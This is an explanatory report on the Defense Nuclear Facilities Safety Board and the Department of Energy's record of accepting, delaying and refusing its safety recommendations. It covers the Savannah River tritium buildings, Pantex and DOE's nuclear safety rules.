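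DOE listed 15 reporting requirements for fiscal 2025, including some standing requirements for a yearly report. Three still lacked a written report at the end of the year, so the count of 13 completed probably includes one that DOE answered only in a briefing. Written answers often took about half a year. DOE did not list the board's deadlines, so its table does not show which answers were late.

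Some of these letters lead DOE to act without a recommendation or an implementation plan. In August 2024 the board wrote to the Secretary about lithium-ion batteries in a new backup power supply at the Device Assembly Facility in Nevada. That December, in response to one of the board's concerns, DOE declared a potential inadequacy in the facility's safety analysis. DOE replied to the letter in March 2025, and at the end of the fiscal year a temporary safeguard was still in force while analysts worked on the problem.

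DOE can also reply that it disagrees, or that it has no plans. In December 2024 the board asked when DOE would move facilities with safety analyses written to a 1994 standard to the 2014 version. DOE answered that it had no department-wide schedule and would decide case by case. In June 2025 the board asked about aging hoists that workers at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant would need to escape from underground. At the September briefing, DOE agreed that the hoists' reliability was a concern but denied there was a safety problem.

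Congress requires DOE to answer the board but leaves the remedy to DOE, so DOE can list a response as completed while the safety problem remains. In Nevada, scientists run experiments about 1,000 feet underground, using high explosive and nuclear material in arrangements designed to avoid a self-sustaining chain reaction. Geological faults cross the tunnels, and an earthquake could topple equipment onto an experimental package and set off the explosive. DOE has known of the faults since at least 1989, but in 2024 the board told the Secretary that nobody had evaluated whether they were active. DOE replied that December that the NNSA was developing plans to investigate them. In 2026 the board's specialists told a meeting of seismologists that DOE had still taken no substantive action, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026).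 DOE's list accurately shows both the report and the briefing on the laboratory's design and operations as delivered.

The board also sends letters that require no action. Many include a staff issue report, in which the technical staff describe a safety problem at one or more sites. In July 2025 the board sent one "for information only" about nuclear operations and maintenance at the Savannah River plant that turns liquid waste into glass. The plant's managers drew up 29 corrective actions in response and had closed 17 of them when DOE reported to Congress. It is unclear from DOE's account whether they acted because the criticism was specific or because they had already spent a year under closer supervision for similar failings.

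### Hearings, subpoenas and resident inspectors

The board can hold hearings anywhere in the country, put witnesses under oath, and subpoena testimony and documents. The chairperson, or a member the chairperson designates, signs each subpoena. If someone refuses to comply, the board can ask a federal court for an order, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt, including with jail. This is the board's only power backed by a penalty, and it covers only evidence. The board could not, for example, get a court to order anyone to fix the sprinkler tank.

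The board is supposed to use compulsion only as a last resort, since DOE already has a general duty to give it "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, people and information. Public hearings also require DOE officials and contractors to explain themselves aloud and on the record, often in front of people who live near the site. Fewer than three members may hold a hearing, although most other formal action requires a quorum.

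The board may also station staff at any defense nuclear facility. These resident inspectors watch operations, talk to the people who run them and write a weekly report, which the board publishes online. They cannot stop work or issue citations.

A short public report can travel a long way. On October 28 a fire broke out in a glovebox at the national laboratory on the Savannah River Site, where workers were recovering a rare type of plutonium. The board published one page about it. From that page, La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* was able to report that:

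- the halon extinguisher did not put out the fire, and a worker breathed the gas;
- the workers were handling "orders of magnitude greater quantities" of material than they had before;
- some emergency responders lacked the right badge markings to get through security;
- the fire burned for 45 minutes.

It is not clear from the coverage whether a resident inspector wrote the page. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists read it and called the fire the result of "a chain of errors." A local watchdog group demanded that DOE release its own report. The NNSA said that the public had never been at risk and that it was reviewing its emergency plans. DOE was answering questions in the national press even though the board had made no recommendation.

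The board can also hire consultants, commission work from the National Academies and, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission consents, take advice from that agency's staff. The board's own staff cannot exceed the equivalent of 130 full-time employees. The original act set the cap at 100. Congress raised it to 150 in 1991 and cut it to 130 from October 2015.

### Why a Secretary might comply

Under Secretary Salgado told Congress in 1987 that publicity would serve the same purpose as a veto. The procedure largely puts his argument into law, and it depends on outsiders being able to see what the board does.

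The board at first claimed that it was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, or the Sunshine Act, which requires multi-member agencies to meet in public. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Energy Research Foundation v. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1990), so both laws apply. The same court later let the board close meetings in which it deliberates on recommendations, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Bd* (1992). Since 2021 members have also been able to discuss business privately if they take no vote, each party on the board has a member present, and the board publishes a summary within two business days. The recommendation and the Secretary's answer are still public unless they contain protected information.

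The Secretary can accept the recommendation about the sprinkler tank by signing a letter, and the larger bills come in later years, perhaps under a successor. To refuse, the Secretary must sign a statement of reasons that goes to the members of six committees, some of whom vote on DOE's budget and some of whom represent the state where the building stands. If the tank later fails, reporters and investigators will look for that statement first. Without a fixed deadline, the Secretary's easiest course would be to promise a reply and never send one.

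The board must also report directly to Congress each year, when the president submits the budget, on the sites' outstanding safety problems and the improvements its work brought about. DOE sends its own report on the same schedule, so a committee can see where the two disagree.

This process depends on someone paying attention, and the six committees have no duty to hold a hearing or even to reply. Glenn's objection about secrecy also still applies. The publication rules do not cover classified information, and the Secretary's own orders can keep certain sensitive unclassified information out of the public version. Since 2019 the board has also had to withhold DOE's internal deliberations if the law protects them. The committees can still receive an explanation that the public cannot, but an explanation hidden from voters and journalists puts less pressure on a Secretary.

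The Secretary also has an incentive to accept recommendations to avoid a public fight, but to carry them out slowly to avoid spending money. If the procedure works as its text suggests, the record should show very few refusals and many late repairs.

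## How often were recommendations accepted, and how long did it take to carry them out?

Secretaries of Energy accepted almost every recommendation, but DOE usually took years to do the work. The board issued 63 recommendations from 1990 to July 2026. For at least 57 of them, about 90 percent, the Secretary accepted some or all of the advice and DOE wrote an implementation plan. In a sample of 30 closed recommendations, the median time from issue to closure was five years. Congress allows one year to carry out a plan.

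### The count

The Department of Energy (DOE) lists all 63 recommendations by number and title. The number gives the year and the order of issue, so 94-1 was the first recommendation of 1994. In July 2026 DOE marked 60 as closed and three as open: 2019-2, on the tritium plants at Savannah River; 2020-1, on DOE's nuclear safety rules; and 2023-1, on moving nuclear material around a site. The list does not include dates or the Secretary's responses.

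Offenhauer lists 51 recommendations from the board's first two decades and found that Secretaries of Energy accepted every one and produced a plan for it. The board paid for that history, so the finding deserves some suspicion. But the board also logs DOE's letters by date on calendar pages, and the complete pages from those years all show an answer and a plan.

Annual reports from the Department of Energy (DOE), official notices and the trade press cover most of the 12 recommendations issued since. DOE told Congress that it had finished its plans for 2011-1 and 2015-1 before fiscal 2019. Nartker and Fletcher (2015) reported the plan for 2014-1 in *DOE Submits Implementation Plan for DNFSB Emergency Response Recommendation*. The board issued that recommendation partly because of DOE's response to a truck fire and a radioactive release at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant.

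| Years | Issued | Accepted, with a plan | Refused at first, in whole or part | Answer not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 31 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 1995–1999 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2000–2004 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2005–2009 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2010–2014 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2015–2019 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020–2024 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025–July 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 63 | 56 | 3 | 4 |

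The table counts each recommendation under the year in its number, so 2023-1 falls under 2023 although the board issued it in January 2024. A recommendation that the board revised and reaffirmed counts once. Recommendation 94-1 and its sequel, 2000-1, count separately, although the second took over the first's unfinished work. "Accepted" includes acceptance with reservations because Offenhauer did not separate the two, so the table cannot show what share DOE accepted in full. The four unknowns are 2009-2, 2010-2, 2012-1 and 2012-2. All four are closed, which suggests that DOE accepted at least part of each, but the board decides when to close a recommendation, so closure does not prove acceptance.

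All three refusals came after 2009. A Secretary issues a "final decision" only after refusing some part of a recommendation and hearing back from the board. DOE published one for 2010-1 and another for 2019-2 (Department of Energy, 2020). In the third case, 2020-1, DOE at first accepted only part of the recommendation, in June 2020. The board revised and reaffirmed it a year later, and the Secretary accepted the new version in September 2021, according to a Federal Register notice. Adding it to the 56 gives the total of 57.

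Secretaries of Energy refused none of the 51 earlier recommendations, but they refused at least part of three of the eight later ones whose answers are known. Eight is a small number, though the change is hard to explain by chance alone. The early board may have avoided refusals by asking for things it knew DOE would accept.

### Why acceptance and completion need separate counts

The Secretary accepts a recommendation by letter. DOE completes it by carrying out every action in the plan, often through contractors and over several budgets. The board closes it separately by writing to say that it no longer needs to track the matter, a practice that isn't part of the statutory procedure. Counting only acceptances would make DOE look almost perfectly responsive, but closures don't show how quickly it agreed.

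Eight recommendations have dates for all or nearly all stages. The dates for seven come from the board's calendar pages, such as *Safe Storage of Fissionable Material Called "Pits"* (a pit is the plutonium core of a warhead). The dates for the eighth, 92-6, come from the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 92-6, Operational Readiness Reviews*.

| Recommendation | Issued | Answered | Plan received | Closed | Years to closure | Dates from |
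|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-1, Savannah River reactor restart | Feb. 22, 1990 | Apr. 10, 1990 | July 13, 1990 | Oct. 27, 1992 | 2.7 | DNFSB |
| 91-1, safety standards program | Mar. 8, 1991 | May 13, 1991 | Aug. 16, 1991 | Oct. 27, 1992 | 1.6 | DNFSB |
| 91-2, K-Reactor safety issues | Mar. 27, 1991 | May 24, 1991 | Aug. 7, 1991 | Oct. 27, 1992 | 1.6 | DNFSB |
| 92-6, readiness reviews | July 6, 1992 | Oct. 19, 1992 | Jan. 15, 1993 | Oct. 24, 1995 | 3.3 | Department of Energy |
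| 99-1, storage of pits | Aug. 11, 1999 | Oct. 14, 1999 | Feb. 2, 2000 | Sept. 9, 2005 | 6.1 | DNFSB |
| 2001-1, Savannah River high-level waste | Mar. 23, 2001 | May 21, 2001 | By June 2002 | Dec. 7, 2011 | 10.7 | DNFSB |
| 2007-1, measuring nuclear material in place | Apr. 25, 2007 | June 28, 2007 | Oct. 24, 2007 | Mar. 19, 2013 | 5.9 | DNFSB |
| 2008-1, fire protection systems | Jan. 29, 2008 | Mar. 20, 2008 | July 25, 2008 | Apr. 22, 2013 | 5.2 | DNFSB |

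DOE was usually prompt with its answers and plans. It answered recommendations within 47 to 105 days, and seven of the eight plans arrived within about six months of the recommendation. When DOE missed a deadline, it was usually by days, such as one day for the 90-1 plan and nine for the answer to 2007-1. The most overdue plan with a recorded due date, for 2008-1, was a month late. It then took years for DOE to carry out the plans and for the board to decide whether it was satisfied.

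The calendars have errors or odd entries. For 2001-1, the board logged that it approved the plan in June 2002 and received it in July 2006. The later date probably belongs to a revision, since DOE eventually reached a fifth revision. The calendar for 90-2, DNFSB's *DOE High Priority Defense Nuclear Facilities*, shows the board approving a plan in September 1993 and receiving it in November 1994. The board's index, DNFSB's *Recommendation Implementation Plan*, skips six recommendations between 92-4 and 95-1, although by Offenhauer's account DOE wrote a plan for each. The calendars also record the board "approving" plans, a step with no legal force.

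The closing year, though not always the exact date, is available for 30 of the 60 closed recommendations: the eight above, the rest of the 1991 group from DNFSB, all six from 1993 in DNFSB's *All Recommendations*, and others from DOE and the trade press. Subtracting the year in a recommendation's number from its closing year gives the time it took to close, to within a year. The times range from one year to 13, with a median of five. The median is between three and four years for the 18 recommendations numbered 1990 to 1993 and about seven years for the 12 numbered 1999 or later.

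The sample includes no recommendations from 1994 to 1998 and leaves out the three still open, so it may understate the delays. It is probably also missing the longest case. In January 2009 the menu on the Department of Energy's website about the board listed ten recommendations, apparently the ones still open, since it left out 2000-2, which the board had closed in August 2007, and included six that the board closed years later. One was 92-4, on a project to build waste tanks at Hanford. If the menu was accurate, that recommendation had been open for at least 16 years.

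### What the board's closure letters certify

Closing dates are a rough guide to when the work ended. The board sometimes closed recommendations in batches. On October 24, 1995, it closed 90-2, 90-5, 90-6, 92-5 and 92-6 in a single letter, and a week later DOE sent its fourteenth and last progress report on 92-6. DOE finished its plans for 2011-1 and 2015-1 well before the board closed those recommendations in fiscal 2019. In such cases the time to closure overstates how long DOE took.

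In the later record, the board more often closed a recommendation while work remained. In 2004 it had asked for better federal oversight of complex, high-hazard operations (Recommendation 2004-1). Peter Winokur, then the chairman, closed that recommendation in May 2014, but ExchangeMonitor (2014) reported that the board had not fully verified the part of DOE's plan concerning the department's own ability to assure safety. Winokur asked for a report and briefing on that ability within six months. He also mentioned recent failures of federal oversight at Los Alamos and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the kind of problem the recommendation addressed.

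The board made its recommendation on Building 235-F at Savannah River in 2012 and closed it in May 2025, about 13 years later. The Department of Energy (DOE) plans to fill the building with grout and put an engineered roof over it, but does not expect to begin until fiscal 2027 or finish until 2030. In its closing letter, the board kept a modified version of its yearly reporting requirement, and DOE sent a report that August.

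The board sometimes kept a recommendation open until DOE did more. In 2002 it objected to a lack of rigor in administrative controls, which are safety rules that people have to follow, such as a limit on how much material may be in a room (2002-3). DOE issued new guidance in 2007, but the board replied that this was not enough, ExchangeMonitor reported. DOE then reviewed its sites to check that staff were applying the guidance, and asked the board to close the recommendation. The board agreed more than a decade after raising the problem, according to ExchangeMonitor (2014).

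Some plans consist mostly of documents, and DOE can complete those fairly quickly. For Recommendation 2009-1, on using statistical estimates of accident risk, DOE set up a working group, revised its safety policy, studied how its sites used such estimates and added a training course. It reported the plan complete at the end of 2013, about four years after the recommendation. Plans that require DOE to process, package or remove nuclear material take longer.

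### Leftover nuclear materials, 1994 to 2013

Weapons production ended in 1992, leaving plutonium, uranium and spent reactor fuel at whatever stage of processing they had reached. Some of this material was dissolved in acid in tanks, and some plutonium was in cans filled with ordinary air. In 1994 the board recommended a better schedule for dealing with the material (94-1). DOE accepted the recommendation, wrote a plan, and issued the plan's first revision on December 28, 1998.

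By January 2000, DOE had turned one batch of material at Savannah River into metal and stored it in about 80 welded stainless steel cans. It had also turned plutonium solutions from one type of spent fuel into metal and put it in similar cans, along with metal it already had. The cans would serve as inner containers under DOE's storage standard. But "severe problems" were still delaying other work that DOE had promised in both versions of the plan, the board wrote in a recommendation published in the Federal Register (2000).

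In Recommendation 2000-1, the board ranked the remaining materials by danger. Liquids came first because they can leak and spread, and because dissolved uranium or plutonium can collect and start a chain reaction. The most urgent were solutions of highly enriched uranium in tanks outside H-Canyon, a processing plant at Savannah River. Plutonium metal and untreated plutonium oxide packed in ordinary air came next, especially in damp climates, followed closely by poorly isolated or packaged residues containing plutonium.

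DOE had accepted Recommendation 94-1, but it planned, replanned and fell behind. The board's main formal response to a missed commitment was to recommend again. The delays continued in 2000, when DOE owed the board a revised plan for Los Alamos by October 31. In a November letter, the Department of Energy (2000) said it needed until December to settle issues raised at an October 20 briefing and in a letter from the board three days later. The board did not approve a plan for Recommendation 2000-1 until 2006, according to Fletcher, a reporter for the newsletter *NS&D Monitor*.

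One of the slow jobs was at Hanford's K Basins, pools where spent fuel had corroded underwater and left radioactive sludge. According to letters DNFSB logged, DOE told the board in June 2007 that it had removed the sludge from the K East basin, and in July that it had put most of the K West sludge into containers. At some point DOE also reported that the cleanup office had only one action left, according to the title of DNFSB's *DOE Informs the Board that all but one of the Remaining Actions*.

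The board closed Recommendation 2000-1 in a letter of December 19, 2013, nearly 14 years after issuing it and about 19 years after issuing 94-1. DOE had completed 47 of its 50 commitments. The other three concerned old vessels and materials at Los Alamos, which DOE was handling in an existing project, and sludge at Hanford's K Basins, some of which was still in the basins. The board reasoned that DOE already had to finish the sludge work under its cleanup agreement for Hanford, a consent order with outside regulators. That was a sensible reason to stop tracking the sludge, but it meant the board was relying on a legally binding obligation to complete work that DOE had not finished under the board's recommendations.

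### Pantex, 2019 to 2025

The board issued Recommendation 2019-1 on February 20, 2019. Its title refers to "uncontrolled hazard scenarios," meaning possible accidents for which the plant, which handles warheads, had no adequate safety control. It also refers to the federal rule that requires every DOE nuclear facility to have a safety basis.

More than six months later, DOE still had not formally accepted or rejected the recommendation. Early that September, the board told DOE to decide by the end of the month, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019). DOE accepted, and the NNSA drew up a plan.

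In January 2024 the NNSA told the board that it had finished every action in the plan. The board kept the recommendation open, and in June it replaced the yearly status briefing with a required briefing on whether the actions had worked. The NNSA gave that briefing on December 10. The board closed the recommendation on January 30, 2025, just under six years after issuing it.

The board based its decision on safety improvements in the hazard analysis for the B61, a nuclear bomb, and on its expectation that the NNSA would make similar changes to the rest of the Pantex safety documents. In the same letter it listed five safety issues that were still open:

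- how the plant puts design features into practice;
- performance criteria for the special tooling that holds warheads;
- the analysis's assumptions about how closely technicians follow procedures;
- soft surfaces, presumably to cushion something that falls;
- footwear that drains static electricity, since a spark is dangerous near explosives.

The board asked for a written report on these issues and on applying any fixes to other weapons. The NNSA sent it on August 21, 2025. DOE told Congress that the report addressed the issues, but it did not describe any fixes.

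In February 2025, less than a month after the closure, the NNSA approved an alternative method for Pantex to maintain its safety basis and still comply with the federal rule named in the recommendation's title. The method may be sound, but the board's staff, who had started to review it on site in December 2023, were still reviewing it at the end of September 2025, months after the recommendation was closed.

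### On-site transport, 2024 to now

Recommendation 2023-1, issued on January 26, 2024, concerned moving radioactive material around Los Alamos. DOE issued its plan for carrying it out on October 7, a little over eight months later, which is about as long as the law allows with every extension.

The plan's one-year target fell on October 7, 2025. In August 2025 DOE sent the board one of the six deliverables, a summary report on the "extent of condition," meaning whether a fault at one place also exists elsewhere. The report is useful because other sites also move nuclear material by road within their boundaries. DOE had started on another deliverable, but told Congress in May 2026 that it had paused all work on its standards and directives, the orders and guides that bind its staff and contractors, "to address Executive Orders." The pause has also held up Recommendation 2020-1. DOE had completed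 11 of that recommendation's 17 milestones before fiscal 2025 and has since reported delays to three more.

DOE's status report told Congress why Recommendation 2023-1 was delayed but omitted the expected completion date, which the law also requires. In July 2026 DOE still listed the recommendation as open. DOE has not refused any part of it, so the Secretary does not have to follow the procedure for a refusal or defend a final decision to Congress. The pause could therefore last for years, and the Secretary would breach only a deadline that DOE routinely misses.

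### Why the board issues fewer recommendations

The board issued 31 recommendations in its first five calendar years and 32 in the three decades since. It issued none in 2016, 2017 or 2018.

The early rush of recommendations came partly from the state of the plants. Judging by the titles in Offenhauer's appendix, seven of the first 31 concerned whether a plant was ready to start or restart, at Savannah River, Rocky Flats and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, and none of the later ones did. With production over, the board had fewer restarts to review, and one of its recommendations dealt with the practice of readiness reviews. In the 1990s it also turned to standards that apply across the complex, so a single recommendation could cover problems it would once have raised plant by plant.

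Disagreement among the members is a better explanation for the 2010s. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises government agencies, interviewed more than 84 people for an assessment that the board commissioned in 2018. It urged the president and Congress to fill all five seats with members who would work together, and the members to agree on the board's jurisdiction and role. Members who disagree about what the board may look into will struggle to agree on a recommendation. In August 2018 the board announced that it would cut its headquarters staff by 43 percent and add eight resident inspectors. Five weeks later Congress barred it from spending money on the plan.

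GAO later wrote that this and other reviews described a decline in the board's planning and effectiveness, driven largely by division, and that the board had become less effective in dealing with Congress and DOE. Consistent with that, the board issued three recommendations between February 2019 and February 2020, after the reviews appeared. But division cannot account for the steepest drop, from 31 recommendations in one five-year period to eight in the next, since John Conway chaired the board from 1989 to 2005 with A. J. Eggenberger as vice chairman throughout. The recovery did not last. GAO found in 2025 that the board had issued only one safety recommendation since early 2020, even though it had fully carried out 36 of 41 management recommendations from these reviews and partly carried out the rest.

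The board has also come to rely on letters. In 2013 its web page *Board Activities* described formal recommendations as its "primary product." In fiscal 2025 it issued none, while its resident inspectors wrote 249 weekly reports, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says*. A reporting requirement is easier to send than a recommendation because it needs no draft period, but it doesn't lead to an implementation plan. The inspector general of the NRC, who also audits the board, noted in 2018 that a requirement can accompany a staff report, ask for a briefing or stand alone as a request for information from a board member.

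Letters have also replaced the last stage of several recommendations. When the board closed 2004-1, 2012-1 and 2019-1, it moved the unresolved issues into reporting requirements. The board still follows those issues, but they no longer appear on the list of open recommendations that Congress sees every year. The evidence that letters have replaced whole recommendations is weaker, because it rests on examples rather than a yearly count of letters.

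Two other causes are plausible, but their effects are harder to judge. The draft stage that Congress added in 2013 may discourage members from starting a recommendation, though the pace had already fallen before then, and the board has issued six recommendations under that rule. Since late 2025, the board has had only one member, two short of the quorum it needs to issue a recommendation.

The number of recommendations fell more than the work they involved, because recommendations differ so much in size. Two of the board's seven recommendations in 1992 concerned the readiness of one production line at Savannah River, the HB-Line. DOE had to make 50 separate commitments for Recommendation 2000-1, and Recommendation 2020-1 covers the nuclear safety rules for every site the board oversees.

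## What happens when the Secretary refuses?

If the Secretary refuses a second time, the formal procedure ends and DOE does not have to write an implementation plan. DOE has refused an entire recommendation this way at least once, in 2019 and 2020, when the board wanted better protection for people working around the tritium buildings at Savannah River. DOE still made safety improvements there on its own schedule, and the board later obtained yearly reports on them by other means.

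### When DOE first said no

For two decades, DOE did not reject any of the Board's recommendations. In 2011, it rejected at least part of Recommendation 2010-1, which concerned DOE's rules for safety analysis.

DOE refused Recommendation 2019-2, on the tritium buildings, in September 2019. *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), by the activist group SRS Watch, called this the first rejection ever. That is probably right if a rejection means refusing the whole recommendation, though DOE's answers to four earlier recommendations are uncertain.

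The count also depends on what "accept" means. The board valued acceptance for the implementation plan that has to follow, which gives the public a list of promises and dates to check. DOE treated acceptance as agreement to work on the board's concern, without necessarily agreeing that anything was unsafe or saying in advance what it would change. This difference hardly mattered when both sides wanted the same repair, but it mattered a great deal for Recommendation 2020-1, on DOE's nuclear safety rules.

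### The accident the board feared

Breathing tritium gas does little harm, because the body does not retain it. When tritium burns, it becomes radioactive water vapor, which enters through the lungs and skin and mixes with the body's water. The dose is then 15,000 to 20,000 times larger, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2019-02* (2019). The board worried that a building-wide fire, an explosion or a falling crane load would release a large amount of tritium, which would probably ignite. Hundreds of people work in the surrounding area, and a training building with a cafeteria is about 300 meters away.

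The dose estimates came from DOE's own contractors. In 2008 they calculated doses of up to 6,300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) for co-located workers, who are people elsewhere on the site, assumed to be at least 100 meters from the release. They calculated 2 to 13 rem for someone outside the site boundary. In 2013 the contractor found that current methods would raise the worker doses by a factor of up to 7.42 and the public doses by up to 3.45. Those factors don't account for DOE's halving of the permitted amount of tritium in 2011. Later calculations for a revised safety analysis still put some worker doses above 18,000 rem.

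A dose of 100 rem over a short time kills about 1 percent of people, and 300 to 500 rem kills about half of those who get no treatment. Radioactive water delivers its dose more slowly, giving the body time to repair some damage, but at these levels the delay would not help much. The body clears half of the water in about ten days, so someone with a total dose of 18,000 rem would at first receive about 52 rem an hour (18,000 × ln 2 ÷ 240 hours) and would pass 100 rem in two hours. Doctors can speed up the clearing by giving the patient a lot of fluid, which cuts the total dose by up to 60 percent but cannot undo the dose already received. The board's staff doubted that the site's instruments could screen a crowd quickly, so radiation sickness might be the first sign that someone needed treatment.

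DOE's analysts classified several of these accidents as "unlikely," meaning a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 100 each year. At those rates, the chance of a given accident happening at least once in 50 years is between 0.5 percent and about 40 percent. That range is too wide to determine how urgent the repairs were. The board conceded that it lacked the data to be more precise, and it relied mainly on the size of the doses.

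The board had been raising the hazard since 1992. It complained that DOE had twice improved the safety controls and then relaxed them, once by 1999 and again by 2011. In 2011 the NNSA promised a new safety analysis that relied more on engineered controls, such as walls and sprinklers, and less on rules for staff to follow. The contractor delivered the analysis in 2017 and a revision in November 2018, but the NNSA had still not approved it when the board issued its recommendation on June 11, 2019.

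The board asked for quick measures, such as reducing the amount of tritium or the number of people nearby, and for permanent controls that would lower the doses. It also asked DOE to check whether the site and local hospitals could handle a mass-casualty accident. Emergency drills had improved since 2011, but the hardest ones simulated worker doses of less than 5 rem, while the site's emergency planners had calculated doses of up to 700 rem. The site had never practiced evacuating a large number of people after a tritium release.

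### DOE's case for refusing

NNSA Administrator Lisa Gordon-Hagerty refused the entire recommendation on the Secretary's behalf on September 10, 2019. The Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision and Supporting Reasoning* includes her letters. She had made much of the same case in April, in comments on the board's draft.

She argued that the board had misread the purpose of the dose figures. DOE's analysts assume that every building releases all of its tritium within 20 minutes, at ground level, and that all of it turns into water vapor. They use the result to decide how strong the controls need to be, not to predict actual doses. The tritium is actually spread across several buildings, mostly in storage vessels or bound to metal, and the heat of a large fire would lift the cloud. The contractor had estimated that realistic doses from a full tritium fire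 would be less than one twenty-fifth of the official figures, even without accounting for that lift.

This is a good reason not to treat 18,000 rem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the workers were safe. If the reduction held for the worst case, the dose would be about 720 rem. By the board's calculations, a total dose of 750 rem would kill half of untreated people in about a month. DOE could reply that no real fire would release everything, and that a rising cloud, shelter and medical care would lower the dose further. In its comments, DOE gave no figure that included those effects.

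DOE had a stronger case on the risk to the public. It said that even under worst-case assumptions the dose outside the site stayed below 25 rem, the level DOE uses to decide whether a facility needs its highest class of safety controls. A rough calculation supports this, since multiplying the 2008 maximum of 13 rem by 3.45 and halving the result for the reduced tritium gives about 22 rem. The margin was small, though, and the board pointed out that the accidents with the highest public doses were also the ones that threatened the workers.

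DOE also said it was already doing what the board wanted. The contractor had reduced the tritium in the buildings. The new safety analysis would add the walls and fire damper of a storage vault to the list of official safety controls, along with checks on the tank that supplies firefighting water. The contractor had a schedule of 19 commitments for reducing the risk to co-located workers, and DOE planned a new building, the Tritium Finishing Facility, to replace the oldest plant. Gordon-Hagerty said that responding to a recommendation would duplicate this work and slow it.

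She denied that DOE had relaxed its approach to safety. She said that limits on individual tanks had become less useful once analysts began to consider accidents involving whole buildings, and that the reinforced safes that protect tritium containers from a collapsing roof were still official controls. The NNSA conceded that another system, which detects earthquakes and shuts in the tritium, could not qualify as an official control without more analysis and upgrades.

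She cited about 50 emergency drills a year and a large 2018 exercise. She also agreed to an evaluation of the emergency programs the board had listed, including the readiness of local medical services, and promised to share the results. So DOE agreed to do part of what the board's third request asked, although it formally refused all three.

### The board reaffirms and DOE refuses again

DOE explained its decision to the board at a public meeting on October 28. In its reply, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2019) said that DOE had offered nothing substantively new and had not disputed the board's technical analysis. The claim that DOE had not disputed the analysis is hard to reconcile with NNSA's April comments on the doses, though DOE confirmed at the meeting that some calculated worker doses exceeded 6,000 rem.

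DOE names credited controls in the safety basis and must keep them working to a set standard. The board's stronger argument was that DOE was relying partly on uncredited equipment and on general programs such as training and emergency response. The board thought this fell short of DOE's own practice at other dangerous facilities. It added that nobody had shown that the plans would reduce the risk enough, that DOE had not committed to several of the contractor's plans, and that the new building was more than ten years away. It wrote that without an implementation plan, DOE's improvements would "avoid formal scrutiny and accountability."

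The board itself was divided. Jessie Roberson and Joyce Connery voted to reaffirm the recommendation, and the chairman, Bruce Hamilton, voted against (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2019). Hamilton had also opposed the original recommendation, calling it "unnecessary," but as chairman he signed the letter reaffirming it. The split probably made it easier for DOE to refuse.

Hamilton did share his colleagues' view that a 2018 DOE order had tried to put workers outside the board's oversight, and their suspicion that DOE had refused because most of the potential victims were workers. Gordon-Hagerty denied this. She refused again on January 3, 2020, within the 30 days Congress allows, and said, without giving figures, that the risk to workers was comparable to or less than normally accepted industrial risks.

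DOE did not publish the decision until June 11, 2020, more than five months later, in a Federal Register (2020) notice that described its first answer as "full non-acceptance." The trade press article *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020) reported that DOE again avoided a legal argument over who had authority over workers. On June 24 the board sent the Secretary a staff evaluation, which, according to SRS Watch (2020), criticized the steps DOE had taken so far.

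### Reports in place of a plan

In October 2023 the board required reports and briefings from DOE on progress at the tritium buildings, including upgrades, decisions on proposed upgrades and the effect on risk. Such requirements are binding, so the board got some of the information that an implementation plan would have given it, but it still could not hold DOE to a list of promised repairs.

The Department of Energy (DOE) sent a report on May 5, 2025, and briefed the board on May 29. It had put the new safety analysis into effect in October 2024, although Gordon-Hagerty had expected to approve it in 2019. DOE told Congress that the new version added credited controls and improved protection against some fires, crane accidents and vehicle crashes. In April 2026 DOE missed the next yearly report, and many other board requests also went unanswered that year.

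### The dispute over DOE's safety rules

DOE's main nuclear safety regulation, Part 830, requires contractors to prepare a safety basis for their facilities. In August 2018 DOE proposed removing the regulation's definitions of the hazard categories, which sort facilities by how much harm an accident could do and determine which safety requirements apply. It also proposed dropping the requirement that DOE approve the update of each facility's safety analysis every year.

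In February 2020 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board objected in its *Recommendation 2020-01*. It feared that a contractor could bring more radioactive material into an old building without anyone properly checking whether the safety systems could handle it. DOE's deferred maintenance had grown by 25 percent between 2013 and 2017, to $5.9 billion, and DOE had no department-wide process for deciding which aging safety systems to replace. The board asked DOE to create such a process, keep the hazard definitions in the regulation, and turn important guidance into requirements, including the steps a contractor follows to decide whether a change needs DOE's approval.

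The board and DOE agreed that the yearly approvals were not working well. Some documents went back and forth between DOE and its contractors several times. The board wanted DOE to find out why and to keep the approvals in the meantime, while DOE wanted to drop them. DOE had a reasonable case, because contractors would still need its approval for changes that went beyond the analysis already approved. But DOE had not published an analysis of why the yearly process was failing, so it was hard to tell whether dropping the approvals would solve the problem or hide it.

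DOE partly accepted the recommendation on June 11, 2020. It rejected the board's central claim that the new rule would weaken safety, and said the changes would make regulation more effective and efficient. After considering comments from the board and the public, DOE published the final rule that October, ending the required yearly approvals. The board did not revise and reaffirm its recommendation until June 1, 2021. It dropped its request that DOE keep the approvals and instead asked for an independent review of why the yearly process had failed.

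Secretary Jennifer Granholm accepted the revised version on September 8, 2021, 99 days after the board's letter, although Congress allows 30. The Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021) gives her answers to all 13 requests. She accepted the independent review but denied that dropping the approvals had created a safety concern. She accepted a check of whether existing facilities were in the right hazard category, but said the board had too little data to show that any were not. On three requests to amend Part 830, she said DOE would study whether to propose changes but could not promise a result, because federal rulemaking law does not allow an agency to decide the outcome in advance. Her legal point was sound, and it also left DOE free to finish the study without changing anything.

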